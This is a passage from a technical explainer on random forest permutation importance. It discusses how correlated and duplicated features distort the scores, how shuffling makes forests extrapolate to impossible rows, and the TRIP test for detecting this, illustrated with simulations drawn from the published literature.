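- at least one feature is informative;
- the features are independent of each other;
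- the true relationship m between the features and the outcome is bounded, and the forest's predictions converge to it as the table grows;
- each tree draws its rows without replacement;
- no row keeps its own value in a shuffle.

The expected score of an uninformative feature is then exactly zero, for any number of rows or trees. For an informative feature, the expected score approaches the average of [m(X) − m(X′)]² as the numbers of trees and rows increase, where X′ is the row X with that feature replaced by an independent draw.

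Ordinary software breaks the last condition, since a random shuffle may leave some values in place. This probably matters little, because with 57 OOB rows, each row keeps its own value one time in 57, which lowers the expected score by about 2%. The assumption of independent features is much more serious, because it rules out tables like the school's. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns only the average, so a useless feature can still get a high score in one table.

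### What a significant score rejects

Shuffling the outcome breaks its connection with every feature at once. A significant p-value for shoe size therefore shows that its score is higher than we would expect if no feature were related to reading. Shoe size would easily pass this test just by being a proxy for age.

The test based on negative scores has the same limitation. Janitza and colleagues deliberately count a feature as relevant even if it predicts the outcome only through its correlation with another feature. When they kept the real correlations between genes, the test in many settings flagged far more than 5% of the genes with no effect of their own. Shuffling a feature freely also breaks its connection with the other features, so it is unclear which kind of independence a significant score rejects, as Strobl and Zeileis point out.

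Another of Altmann and Tolosi's simulations shows that significance is weak evidence for claim (c), that a feature holds information no other feature has. They built a group of up to 50 near-copies of one hidden feature. The hidden feature matched a yes/no outcome in 75% of rows, and each copy differed from the hidden feature in 5% of rows. As the group grew, the Gini importance of each copy fell towards zero, but all 50 remained significant. A single copy matches the outcome in about 72.5% of rows, and perfect knowledge of the hidden feature would raise that to 75%. Once a classifier has one copy, the other 49 together can therefore add at most about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

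## How correlated features share splits and credit

In Altmann and Tolosi's simulation, the importance of each near-copy fell as the group grew, although no copy became less informative, because the same splits were shared among more features. This sharing happens while the trees grow, before anyone shuffles a feature, so a correlated feature's score depends partly on how often the trees split on another feature from its group instead.

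### How a proxy wins a split

At a tree's first split, the algorithm scores each feature separately. In the school's table, it doesn't test whether shoe size would add anything to age. It can therefore choose shoe size if age isn't among the candidate features, or if age happens to separate the pupils in this tree's sample slightly less well.

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) describe a real case that Silber and Rosenbaum had studied. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths. But hospitals that take very ill patients have more of both, and among equally ill patients the link between complications and deaths disappears. A tree that predicts deaths could still split first on the complication rate, because that rate predicts deaths well on its own.

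Later splits use only the rows in their own branch. Once a tree has separated the pupils under 7, the children in that branch are closer in age, so shoe size is much less useful for splitting them. It still helps somewhat because the branch contains both five-year-olds and six-year-olds, and the six-year-olds have bigger feet. In any branch where the tree hasn't yet split on age, shoe size is still a good substitute for age.

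How often two rivals meet depends on mtry. In a table with p features, if one rival is on offer at a node, the other is also on offer with probability

(mtry − 1) / (p − 1)

With 60 features and an mtry of 8, the feature that a proxy stands in for is not a candidate at 88% of the nodes where the proxy is. With an mtry of 1, the two are never candidates at the same node.

In plain bagging, age and shoe size are both candidates at every node, and the one that splits that node's rows better is always chosen over the other. If age is clearly the better predictor, nearly every tree starts with age, and shoe size helps only with what age leaves unexplained. If the two are close, shoe size will give the better split in some trees because each tree uses a different resample of the rows. Exact copies tie at every node, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. A program that always kept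 the first column would give one copy all the splits and the other a score of exactly zero.

The better predictor at a node isn't always a cause of the outcome, though. Suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent features, each with a variance of 1. A fifth feature has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.45 with each of the four. Each of the four has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, while the fifth has a correlation of 4 × 0.45 / 2 = 0.9 because it is correlated with all of them. In plain bagging, the fifth feature would take the first split in practically every tree. A smaller mtry would let the real causes take the first split in some trees.

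*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) has a simulation with a similar outcome. Over 1,000 runs, the informative features scored highest when all features were independent or equally correlated, but the noise features scored highest when the correlations were uneven. These were impurity scores, so they show the effect of competition between features without any shuffling.

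### Twelve features, four of them correlated

Strobl and colleagues studied this competition in simulated tables with twelve features and a numerical outcome:

y = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃ + 0x₄ − 5x₅ − 5x₆ − 2x₇ + 0x₈ + noise

The remaining features, x₉ to x₁₂, also have coefficients of zero. Every feature has a variance of 1. The first four have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and each of the other eight is independent of all other features. The coefficients of x₅ to x₈ match those of x₁ to x₄ in size, so any difference in importance between, say, x₁ and x₅ must come from the correlation.

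Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reran the design and calculated each feature's correlation with the outcome, ignoring the other features. x₄ does not affect the outcome, but it is positively correlated with three features that do. Its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, and dividing by the outcome's standard deviation of about 13.8 gives a correlation of 0.78. The average correlation in the simulated tables was 0.79. x₅, which does affect the outcome, has a weaker correlation of −0.36.

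The table gives these correlations and the permutation scores that two simple models would produce. If a model multiplies a feature by a weight a, shuffling the feature raises the squared error by 2a² on average. The weight is the feature's coefficient in the true formula, and its covariance with the outcome in the best model that uses only that feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Correlation with outcome | Score in a model with only this feature | Score in the true formula |
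|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 5 | 0.82 | 255 | 50 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0.80 | 242 | 8 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.78 | 233 | 0 |
| x₅, x₆ | −5 | −0.36 | 50 | 50 |
| x₇ | −2 | −0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| x₈ to x₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tree chooses its first split by comparing the features much as the single-feature models do, so x₄ looks far better than x₅. Later splits can combine features and bring the tree closer to the true formula.

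Strobl and colleagues grew their forests with cforest. With an mtry of 1, a tree has to split on whichever feature it draws. The trees made their first split on x₃ and x₄ as often as on x₁ and x₂, and almost as often on features unrelated to the outcome, because the stopping rule was too lax to prevent useless splits.

With a larger mtry, x₃ and x₄ made fewer first splits than x₁ and x₂, but still more than x₅ and x₆. A larger mtry makes x₄ more likely to compete with x₁, x₂ or x₃ for a split, which helps explain this. When x₄ is a candidate, the chance that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all absent falls from 51% at an mtry of 3 to 2% at an mtry of 8.

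Across all the splits in a tree, the correlated features lost most of their advantage, but the trees still split on x₃ and x₄ more often than on their uncorrelated counterparts, x₇ and x₈.

The rerun used 500 tables of 2,000 rows, with 5,000 trees per forest, and compared randomForest with cforest. At mtry values of 3 and 8, both programs again selected the correlated features more often for the first split. But over all splits, both selected x₅ and x₆ slightly more often than x₁ and x₂. This difference was larger at an mtry of 8, where correlated features are more often candidates for the same split.

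Nicodemus and colleagues, a team that included Strobl, found that forests prefer correlated features at the first split, and only when those features are associated with the outcome, but prefer uncorrelated features across all splits or when no feature matters. This showed that two earlier, seemingly contradictory observations were both right. Strobl and colleagues had concluded that forests prefer correlated features, and a year later Nicodemus and Malley reported that forests prefer uncorrelated ones unless the effects are very large.

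The two groups had also grown their trees to different depths, and Nicodemus and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to this. Depth probably matters because x₁ to x₄ mostly carry one shared signal. Once a few splits have captured most of it, splitting on x₅ or x₆ improves predictions more than splitting on x₁ to x₄ again, so deeper trees contain more splits on x₅ and x₆.

In the 2008 study, free shuffling gave all four correlated features much higher scores than their coefficients would suggest, especially when mtry was small. In the rerun with free shuffling and an mtry of 1, x₁ and x₂ scored higher than x₃ and x₄, but each of the four scored higher than the uncorrelated feature with the same size of coefficient. As mtry rose to 3 and then 8, the scores of x₃ and x₄ fell relative to those of the four features with strong effects, and the scores matched the coefficients more closely.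 The two programs ranked the features identically at every mtry.

According to the rerun's conclusions, a *large* mtry can inflate the scores of correlated features. This is hard to reconcile with the falling scores of x₃ and x₄. The claim may refer to x₁ and x₂, whose scores often stayed above those of x₅ and x₆.

Strobl and colleagues attribute the high scores to the trees' choice of splits and to free shuffling, which also breaks a feature's connection with the other features. The choice of splits isn't a fault in the measurement, because a forest that has learned to use x₄ in place of x₁ does depend on x₄ for its accuracy. The score therefore supports claim (b), but we can't conclude from it that x₄ affects the outcome or holds information the other features lack.

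Nicodemus and colleagues place the forest's scores between those of single-feature models and those of a model with all the features, which matches the last two columns of the table. They think the higher scores can be useful in a first search of the whole genome. Genetic markers close together on a chromosome tend to be correlated, so a cluster of high scores can help to locate a gene even if most markers in the cluster have no effect. The same scores could be misleading in a small study that aims to find the influential features within a correlated group.

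Dividing each importance by its standard error changes the ranking again. In the rerun, x₅ and x₆ had the highest scaled scores because the trees used them more often and their standard errors were smaller.

Nicodemus and colleagues also set every coefficient to zero and kept the correlations. The trees then split on the uncorrelated features more often, even at the first split. With no real signal, the split goes to the feature with the strongest chance association with the outcome, and correlated features tend to have similar chance associations. If x₁ to x₄ were exact copies and all twelve features were available for the split, there would be only nine distinct candidates. Each uncorrelated feature would be used one time in nine, and the four copies would share the remaining ninth, so each would be used one time in 36.

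In randomForest, the correlated features scored about 0.014 higher than the others regardless of mtry, and in cforest the gap was below 0.001. Nicodemus and colleagues call the 0.014 gap negligible. The outcome in this test is pure noise with a variance of at most 0.5, so that gap is at least about 3% of the variance, which is small but might still affect a ranking of very weak features. Still, correlation alone creates very little importance here. x₃ and x₄ have large scores because their correlated partners do affect the outcome.

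### Two identical copies

Correlated features in the twelve-feature design look more important than their coefficients warrant. When a feature is duplicated exactly, though, each copy can look much less important than it should, given the information it carries.

Suppose two classes each make up half the rows, and a yes/no feature, A, matches the class in 90% of the rows in each. If every tree is a single split on A, each tree's error is 10%. Shuffling A makes it match the class only half the time, which raises the error to 50%, so the per-tree score is 0.40.

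If we add a second column, B, identical to A, and each tree splits on one or the other with equal chance, the forest's predictions don't change. But shuffling A now affects only half of the trees. Those trees lose 0.40 each and the others lose nothing, so A's average score over all trees is 0.20, and so is B's. With k identical columns, each one scores 0.40/k.

The forest-vote score falls much further. Suppose a row's true value is "yes" and A is shuffled separately for each tree. The half of the trees that use B still vote "yes". The trees that use A receive random values, so about half of them also vote "yes". About 75% of all votes are therefore "yes", and the forest's prediction doesn't change. In a large forest this happens on practically every row, so A scores about 0, and so does B by the same argument.

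The result is different again if all the trees share one shuffled column, as they do when the analyst uses a separate test set. The shuffled value of A is wrong for half of the rows, and every tree that uses A casts the same wrong vote on them. If those trees are in the majority, they decide the forest's prediction, so its error rises to 50% and A scores 0.40. B scores 0 because too few trees use it to change the prediction.

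| How the score is computed | A alone | A and B | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-tree | 0.40 | 0.20 each | 0.13 each |
| Forest vote, separate shuffle for each tree | 0.40 | about 0 each | about 0 each |
| Forest vote, one shared shuffle | 0.40 | 0.40 for the copy with more trees, 0 for the other | 0 each |

In a forest of 501 trees, a typical division would be 260 trees on one copy and 241 on the other. With a shared shuffle, the copy with 19 more trees looks essential and the other looks useless, even though the two columns are identical. Regrowing the forest with another random seed would reverse the ranking about half the time. If only each row's OOB trees vote, the majority can differ from row to row, and a nearly evenly divided forest can give each copy a score between 0 and 0.40.

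With three copies, none normally has a majority, so all three score 0 under a shared shuffle. Each score is correct for its own column, because the forest would predict just as well if that column alone were shuffled. But an analyst who deleted every feature that scored 0 would remove the signal the copies carry and raise the error from 10% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

These trees are much simpler than those in a real forest. The shuffle also creates rows where two identical columns differ, which never happens in the data.

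### Larger groups

Toloşi and Lengauer (2011) studied how scores behave in groups of correlated features and called the problem "correlation bias". *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) summarises Toloşi and Lengauer's two main observations, that the score of a correlated feature depends on how many others are in its group and that a strong predictor in a group can score lower than a weaker one outside it. Gregorutti and colleagues then proved, for a regression model with normally distributed features, that scores fall towards zero faster in larger groups.

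They also give an example with two features that each correlate at 0.7 with the outcome and at 0.9 with each other, and four independent features that each correlate at 0.6 with the outcome. In the forest's ranking, all four independent features came ahead of the two stronger ones.

This result differs from the twelve-feature one, where the correlated features scored higher, because the comparison is different. In the twelve-feature design, x₁ and x₅ have coefficients of the same size, but x₁ scores higher because it is a much better predictor on its own. In the example from Gregorutti and colleagues, the paired features are only slightly better predictors than the independent ones, so sharing credit is enough to make them score lower. In the same forest, a correlated feature's score can therefore overstate its own effect and understate how well it predicts alone.

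Dilution can be slower than the 1/k of the identical-copy example. Genuer, Poggi and Tuleau, in *Random Forests: some methodological insights*, simulated a two-class problem with 100 rows and 200 features, of which only six, in two groups of three, were informative. They added 1, 10 or 20 new features, each correlated at 0.9 with the strongest informative feature, and grew 2,000 trees with an mtry of 100.

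The scores in that feature's group fell steadily as they added near-copies, while the other group's scores didn't change. Even with 20 near-copies, the highest score in the group was still about a third of the strongest feature's original score. An equal split among the 21 features would have left each with less than a twentieth. Some of the group's scores were low but still distinguishable from noise.

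One likely reason is that near-copies differ from one another. After a tree splits on one, splitting on another can still improve the prediction within that branch, so a single tree may depend on several. Exact copies give a tree less reason to use several, because repeating a cut on a second copy doesn't divide the data any further.

Genuer and colleagues also mention that they didn't see the inflated scores that Strobl and colleagues had reported. That isn't surprising, since Genuer and colleagues were adding copies of one feature, which share its credit. When they added copies to both groups, the scores fell in both and the balance between the groups stayed about the same. In the table without copies, raising mtry from 14 to 100 more than doubled the scores of the informative features, and raising it to 200 increased them again.

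The blog post *Feature Correlation and Feature Importance Bias with Random Forests* reports a simpler version of the experiment. The label and five useless features were random yes/no values, and the table also contained 1, 5, 10 or 25 exact copies of the label. Across 100 simulations, each copy's score fell as the number of copies rose. The same happened with noisy copies, which took the label's value 75% of the time and a random yes/no value otherwise, so they matched the label 87.5% of the time.

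The total importance of a group of correlated features can be much steadier than its division among the members. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes a water-monitoring table in which some columns had five altered copies each. The ranking within a group of copies was unstable under SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. But temperature and its copies together accounted for 50.1% of the total importance, and a measure of dissolved solids and its copies accounted for 33.0%. Temperature still ranked first and dissolved solids second when all the copies were removed.

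Near-copies aren't the only source of redundancy, because a feature can also be redundant with a combination of others. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, use a table of wheat kernels from three varieties. One of its seven measurements is compactness, which someone calculated from two others:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

Compactness helps to tell the varieties apart when it is the only measurement, but its score in the full forest is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an error that needs correcting. The score is misleading only as a measure of whether compactness is related to variety at all. It is a reasonable measure of whether this forest needs compactness, or whether compactness adds anything to area and perimeter.

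### Breiman's diabetes data

A redundant feature can also score highly, as Breiman found in *Random Forests* using data on 768 people with eight features each. He grew 1,000 trees with an mtry of 1 and scored each feature by the rise in the forest's OOB error. Feature 2 was by far the most important, followed by feature 8 and then feature 6.

He then grew new forests on selected features. For each selection, he set aside a random 10% of the rows as a test set and averaged the error over 100 repetitions.

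| Features in the forest | Test error |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |
| All eight | 23.1% |

Adding feature 8 to feature 2 lowers the error by 0.3 percentage points, or about two people in 768. Adding feature 6 instead lowers it by 3.3 points, half the improvement from adding all seven other features. Feature 8 ranks above feature 6 in the original forest, but it lowers the error much less when added to a forest that already has feature 2.

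Breiman's explanation names the wrong variable. He tries to explain why "variable 6" seems important but doesn't help once feature 2 is in the forest. His numbers fit feature 8, and a few sentences later he says that feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2 and so adds no accuracy.

Breiman explains the effect by imagining two identical features. He reasons that a random forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, yet adding one to a forest that already has the other does not improve it. The two increases would be equal, but they need not be large. In the single-split example above, both would be close to zero under the forest-vote score that Breiman was using. The trees in his real forest were deep, and each could use both feature 2 and feature 8, so shuffling feature 8 could make many trees vote wrongly at once.

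The mtry of 1 probably helped feature 8 as well. Because features 2 and 8 were never candidates at the same node, the trees used feature 8 whenever they drew it, even if feature 2 would have made a better split. However, Breiman repeated the scoring with a different kind of forest, in which each split used the better of two weighted sums of three features, and the relative sizes of the scores stayed fairly stable. A feature's high score can therefore persist from one forest to another even if the feature adds almost nothing to the other features.

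## Shuffling creates combinations the trees never saw

The shuffle itself also affects the scores of correlated features, because shuffling shoe size breaks its connection with age as well as with reading.

Strobl and colleagues explain the consequence by comparing the permutation score to a permutation test. Such a test shuffles the data in a way that would make no difference if some null hypothesis were true, so any difference is evidence against the hypothesis. If Y is the outcome, X the feature and Z all the other features, free shuffling makes no difference when

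P(Y, X, Z) = P(Y, Z) × P(X)

The null hypothesis is that X is independent of the outcome and the other features taken together. A positive score is evidence against this joint hypothesis, but not specifically against X being independent of the outcome. Shoe size might score well because it is related to reading or because it is related to age, and the school probably cares only about the relation to reading.

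Strobl and colleagues also describe the hypothesis as two separate conditions, that X is independent of Y and of Z. Even together, these are weaker than the formula. In the earlier coin-flip example, where the outcome is 1 when two flips differ, each flip is independent of the outcome and of the other flip, but shuffling one flip would raise a perfect classifier's error from 0 to 50%. So a score can be positive even when both conditions hold.

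A feature can also violate the hypothesis and score zero, as date of birth did in the tree that never split on it.

### Rows that could not exist

If a feature is independent of the others, shuffling it produces ordinary combinations. Otherwise, some of the new rows combine values that never occur together, such as a five-year-old with size 36 shoes. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Predicting for combinations that are absent or rare in the training data is called extrapolation.

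The problem is especially clear when one feature is calculated from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes images of light flashes with a density feature equal to

log₁₀(size / (width × length))

The table also contains size, width and length. Shuffling density on its own therefore produces images whose density contradicts their other measurements.

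Some of the rows that shuffling creates are unlikely but not impossible. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Thomas Altmann shuffles the day of the week in a table of bike rentals and gets a Wednesday that is not a working day, which could be a public holiday.

Shuffling can produce a large share of strange rows even when no formula connects the features. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) plot 100 points for two features with a correlation of 0.9, then shuffle one of them. Many of the shuffled points land far outside the original cloud. If both features are normally distributed with variance 1, their values differ by more than 1.34 in about 3 of every 1,000 real rows, but in about 340 of every 1,000 shuffled rows.

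### How a tree predicts for an impossible row

A tree makes a prediction for any row, however unusual, because every split sends the row one way or the other. Suppose shuffling gives a five-year-old who can't read a shoe size of 36. One tree splits first on shoe size and puts everyone with size 32 or larger in a single leaf. All the training pupils in that leaf are at least 8 and can read, so the tree predicts "yes". Another tree splits only on age and still predicts "no". The two trees would nearly always agree on real pupils, so the training data gave little reason to prefer one over the other.

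*Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of Hooker and colleagues' paper, shows the same effect in a very simple simulation. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect on it. Both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian copula, a standard way to make features rise and fall together, gives them a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch grew a forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times.

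On a plot with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the training rows lie along the diagonal. Contours of equal prediction should be vertical because only x₁ matters. They were roughly vertical among the training rows but tilted towards the diagonal outside them. The forest's predictions there depended on x₂, so x₂ got an importance score it should not have had.

The tilt comes from the shape of the leaves. If both features of a row are 0.1 and the shuffle changes x₂ to 0.9, the right prediction is still 0.1. The new row is in the top left corner of the plot, where there are no training rows. Each leaf is a rectangle that contains training rows, so a leaf that covers this corner must extend beyond it. The tree predicts about 0.1 if the leaf extends down the left side to rows where both values are low, and about 0.9 if it extends across the top to rows where both are high.

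If a quarter of the trees have the second kind of leaf, the forest predicts 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, and its squared error for this row is 0.04. The average squared error of the individual trees is 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16. The per-tree score would therefore rise four times as much as a score based on the forest's combined prediction.

Hooker and Mentch call the training rows that could share a leaf with a given row its potential nearest neighbours. For an ordinary row, these are mostly similar rows, but in their example of a shuffled row in a corner with no data, the neighbours include almost every row in the table.

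This happens only if the trees split on x₂, which they will often do when x₁ isn't a candidate. For regression, randomForest's default mtry is a third of the features, rounded down but at least 1, so with two features each node considers only one.

Mentch and Hooker argue in *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) that free shuffling may measure how a forest extrapolates at least as much as the signal it has learned.

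### Ten features, two of them correlated

We can call a score too high only if we know what it should have been. Hooker and colleagues distinguish two effects of free shuffling. The first is that it treats correlated features as if someone could change one without the other. This happens even when we shuffle the inputs to the exact formula that produced the outcome, and whether it makes sense depends on the application. The second is the additional error from shuffling the inputs to a model estimated from data, which may be wrong about the unusual rows that shuffling creates.

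They isolate the second effect with a linear formula, for which the correct scores are easy to calculate:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Shuffling a feature with coefficient β raises the squared error of the true formula by 2β²/12 on average. This increase depends only on β, so the correlations don't affect the correct scores.

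| Feature | Coefficient | Score in the true formula | Rank (1 = least important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| x₁ to x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | tied for 4 to 8 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

Hooker and Mentch generated 50 tables of 2,000 rows with all ten features independent, and 50 more in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. On each table, they trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and an ordinary least-squares regression. They shuffled the training rows for all three models and recorded the forest's OOB scores.

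When the features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, least squares still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient as the pair. They often ranked the pair above x₉ as well, although x₉'s correct score is 44% higher.

This could matter to analysts, who often shorten a list of features by repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked one and growing a new forest. Hooker and colleagues point out that an analyst doing this might keep both x₁ and x₂, which largely repeat each other, and discard features that would have added more.

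A correlation of 0.9 is high, so Hooker and Mentch also varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the size of the table from 100 to 5,000 rows, with 20 simulations for each combination. They gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 0.8, so the pair should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. In small tables, any correlation above zero made the pair look more important than those three, especially in the OOB scores. As the tables grew, this error disappeared for weak correlations. For strong correlations it shrank, but the pair's average rank never fell below 5, where rank 1 is the least important. The paper's text gives 5 as the correct value, but the caption to the results gives 4. The caption is right, because x₁, x₂ and x₈ tie for ranks 3 to 5. By that measure, strongly correlated pairs still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

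### Why both features score too high

Extrapolation explains how a useless feature can take some credit from a useful one, but Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why two features with equal effects both score too high. They add that correlated features whose effects have the same sign push the outcome in the same direction. In the ten-feature formula, x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 0.17 when the two are independent and about 0.32 when they are correlated. The trees therefore split on at least one of them more often. The extra splits also reduce edge bias, which is a forest's tendency to predict values too close to the middle when a feature is near either end of its range.

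Scoring each tree separately probably inflates the pair's scores further. In an extreme case, x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical and each tree uses only one of them, so half the trees predict with 2x₁ in place of x₁ + x₂. Shuffling x₁ raises the squared error of those trees by 2 × 2²/12 = 0.667 and doesn't affect the others. The average is 0.333, twice the correct score and well above x₉'s 0.240. If we instead give all the trees the same shuffled column and score their combined prediction, which weights x₁ and x₂ equally, the score returns to 0.167. Real trees use both features, so the difference should be smaller, but this inflation would fit the finding that OOB scores degraded most in small tables.

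Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, repeated the ten-feature experiment with 1,000 tables for each correlation. The forest again ranked x₁ and x₂ higher as the correlation between them increased, while a linear model ranked them correctly at every correlation. When x₁ had a coefficient of zero, the forest ranked it too high once the correlation reached 0.5, and the rank of x₂, which did have an effect, fell slightly.

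The same problem can arise in forests that predict survival times. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) simulated 500 tables at each of several sizes, with four features, one of which had zero importance. As the tables grew, permutation scores tended to rank that feature last when it was uncorrelated with the others, but correlation with a useful feature could disrupt the ranking.

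### Which models go wrong

Hooker and Mentch conclude that free shuffling misleads when an analyst uses a flexible model on correlated features. Their least-squares results show that correlation alone isn't enough, and their results with independent features show that flexibility alone isn't either. They mean that it misleads about the data. Hooker and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of the score the true formula would give and say they are not conducting a "model audit", so a score that is wrong in this sense could still describe the forest accurately.

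Altmann's simulation suggests that the size of the problem depends on the model. The outcome was the sum of four equally important features plus noise, with 1,000 rows and a correlation between the first two features that ranged from 0 to 0.99. All four features should have had an average importance rank of 2.5, where 1 is the most important. But when the correlation was above 0.5, a random forest gave the correlated pair an average rank of about 1.5 and the other two about 3.5. A support vector machine, another flexible method, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A linear model gave the four features such similar scores that their order was more or less random, as it should be. Altmann repeated the train-test split only ten times, so the exact ranks are less reliable than the pattern.

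In Hooker and Mentch's two-feature example, the predictions of 100 neural networks varied more from one network to another the farther the inputs were from the training rows. Shuffling can then raise a network's error because its predictions in empty regions are erratic, whereas a forest's predictions there are wrong in a consistent direction.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature experiment and got a different result for neural networks. They used 2,000 rows, a correlation of 0.9 and 50 repetitions, and shuffled new test rows. Free shuffling raised the scores of x₁ and x₂ in the random forest, but in the network and the linear model the scores stayed close to their values for independent features. The likely reason is that this network had learned the linear formula almost perfectly and could extrapolate it to regions without data. Its average squared error on new rows was about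 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, while the forest's was 0.12.

Borgonovo and colleagues also use a different standard for the correct score, in which each feature varies only as much as the other features allow. At this correlation, that standard gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0.033, compared with 0.167 in the table above. Even the linear model's scores are then five times too high, although they agree with the true formula. Whether free shuffling misleads in a linear model therefore depends on the analyst's question.

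A regression with products of features can make much larger errors on these new combinations. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows, 13 features and home values as the outcome. On test rows, it explained about 92% of the variance, more than a neural network (85%) or a random forest (80%). Yet shuffling the feature for land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, and shuffling the crime rate raised it by about 95. The outcome's variance is 84.3, so predicting the average value for every home would have given a far smaller error than using the model with shuffled zoning. When they shuffled in a way that preserved the connections between features, the two increases fell to 0.72 and 0.65.

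The random forest's scores changed much less. Each leaf predicts an average of training outcomes, so a forest's predictions can't go outside the range of those outcomes, while a product of two features has no such limit. The network fell in between, and its score for access to highways was about four times as high with free shuffling as with the restricted version. The regression had the worst scores despite having the best test accuracy of the three, which is possible because test accuracy is measured on ordinary rows and not on impossible ones.

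A model's flexibility is therefore only a rough guide to whether it is at risk. The risk depends on whether the model's predictions remain sensible away from the training rows. Zhu and Apley reach a similar conclusion from their simulations. Their alternative to free shuffling, which avoids extrapolation, ranked features much like free shuffling when the model extrapolated reliably, and agreed better with reasonable definitions of the correct answer when it didn't.

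### Testing for extrapolation

An analyst with real data has no true formula to compare scores with. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose checking how far the shuffled rows are from the training rows that determine their predictions. TRIP stands for Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation, and it works as follows:

1. Add a baseline feature of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the table, then grow the forest.
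2. Shuffle one of the real features. For each row, find the training rows in the same leaf in every tree, and average the row's distance from all of them.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline feature instead.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first for each row, and average the differences.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within rows, recalculate the average difference, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages more extreme than the real one.

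The baseline is independent of everything else, so shuffling it creates no unusual combinations. The forest is probably extrapolating if shuffling shoe size puts pupils much further from the others in their leaves than shuffling the baseline does.

Foote and Krizanc first tested this on a sum of eight features, with a correlation of 0.75 between the first two. They generated ten tables of 500 rows and shuffled each feature 25 times per table. The p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair made up of the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but each nearly determines the other, so a table of correlations would have missed them.

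In a third simulation, six of the eight features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group. Free shuffling ranked the two independent features last, while a conditional score, which shuffles a feature only among similar rows, ranked them first. TRIP flagged the six correlated features. When the correlation in one group was only 0.25, the middle half of TRIP's p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.75, and the free and conditional scores nearly agreed.

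Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth, so their results don't establish that the forest's predictions were wrong. In their first simulation, the correlated features have a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1. Even with the true formula, each of them would score 2 under free shuffling but only 2 × (1 − 0.75²) = 0.875 under ideal conditional shuffling. A large gap between the two scores can therefore appear without any extrapolation error. A low p-value shows that the shuffled rows are unusually far from the training rows, so the predictions for them may be poor.

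The p-value also depends on the number of rows. Even a slight increase in distance will be statistically significant if there are enough rows, and a serious increase may fail to reach significance in a small table. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual 0.05 threshold and suggest that higher p-values could still justify a slower method when several features have similar scores. The choice of distance measure matters too, because a feature in large units can dominate the total unless the analyst rescales it. Foote and Krizanc leave the effect of this choice to future work.

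The signal was less clear on real data. Foote and Krizanc used 13 chemical measurements to predict which of three grape varieties each of 178 wines came from. Features whose free scores most exceeded their conditional scores, including proline and alcohol, tended to have lower p-values than features whose two scores were close.

TRIP works poorly when there are many features, because all the distances become similar. In simulated tables of 50 to 150 rows with correlated groups of ten features, the p-values rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, whichever distance formula Foote and Krizanc used. More rows helped only slightly. They address the problem by combining the features into a few weighted sums before growing the forest.

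Foote and Krizanc tried this on prostate cancer data with 102 training patients and 34 test patients, reducing 630 genes to seven sums. The three sums with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between free and conditional scores. Foote and Krizanc did not expect strong results with so few test patients. The new forest also splits on sums of genes, so its scores can't show whether shuffling a single gene in the original forest would have caused extrapolation.

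## What the score measures in large samples

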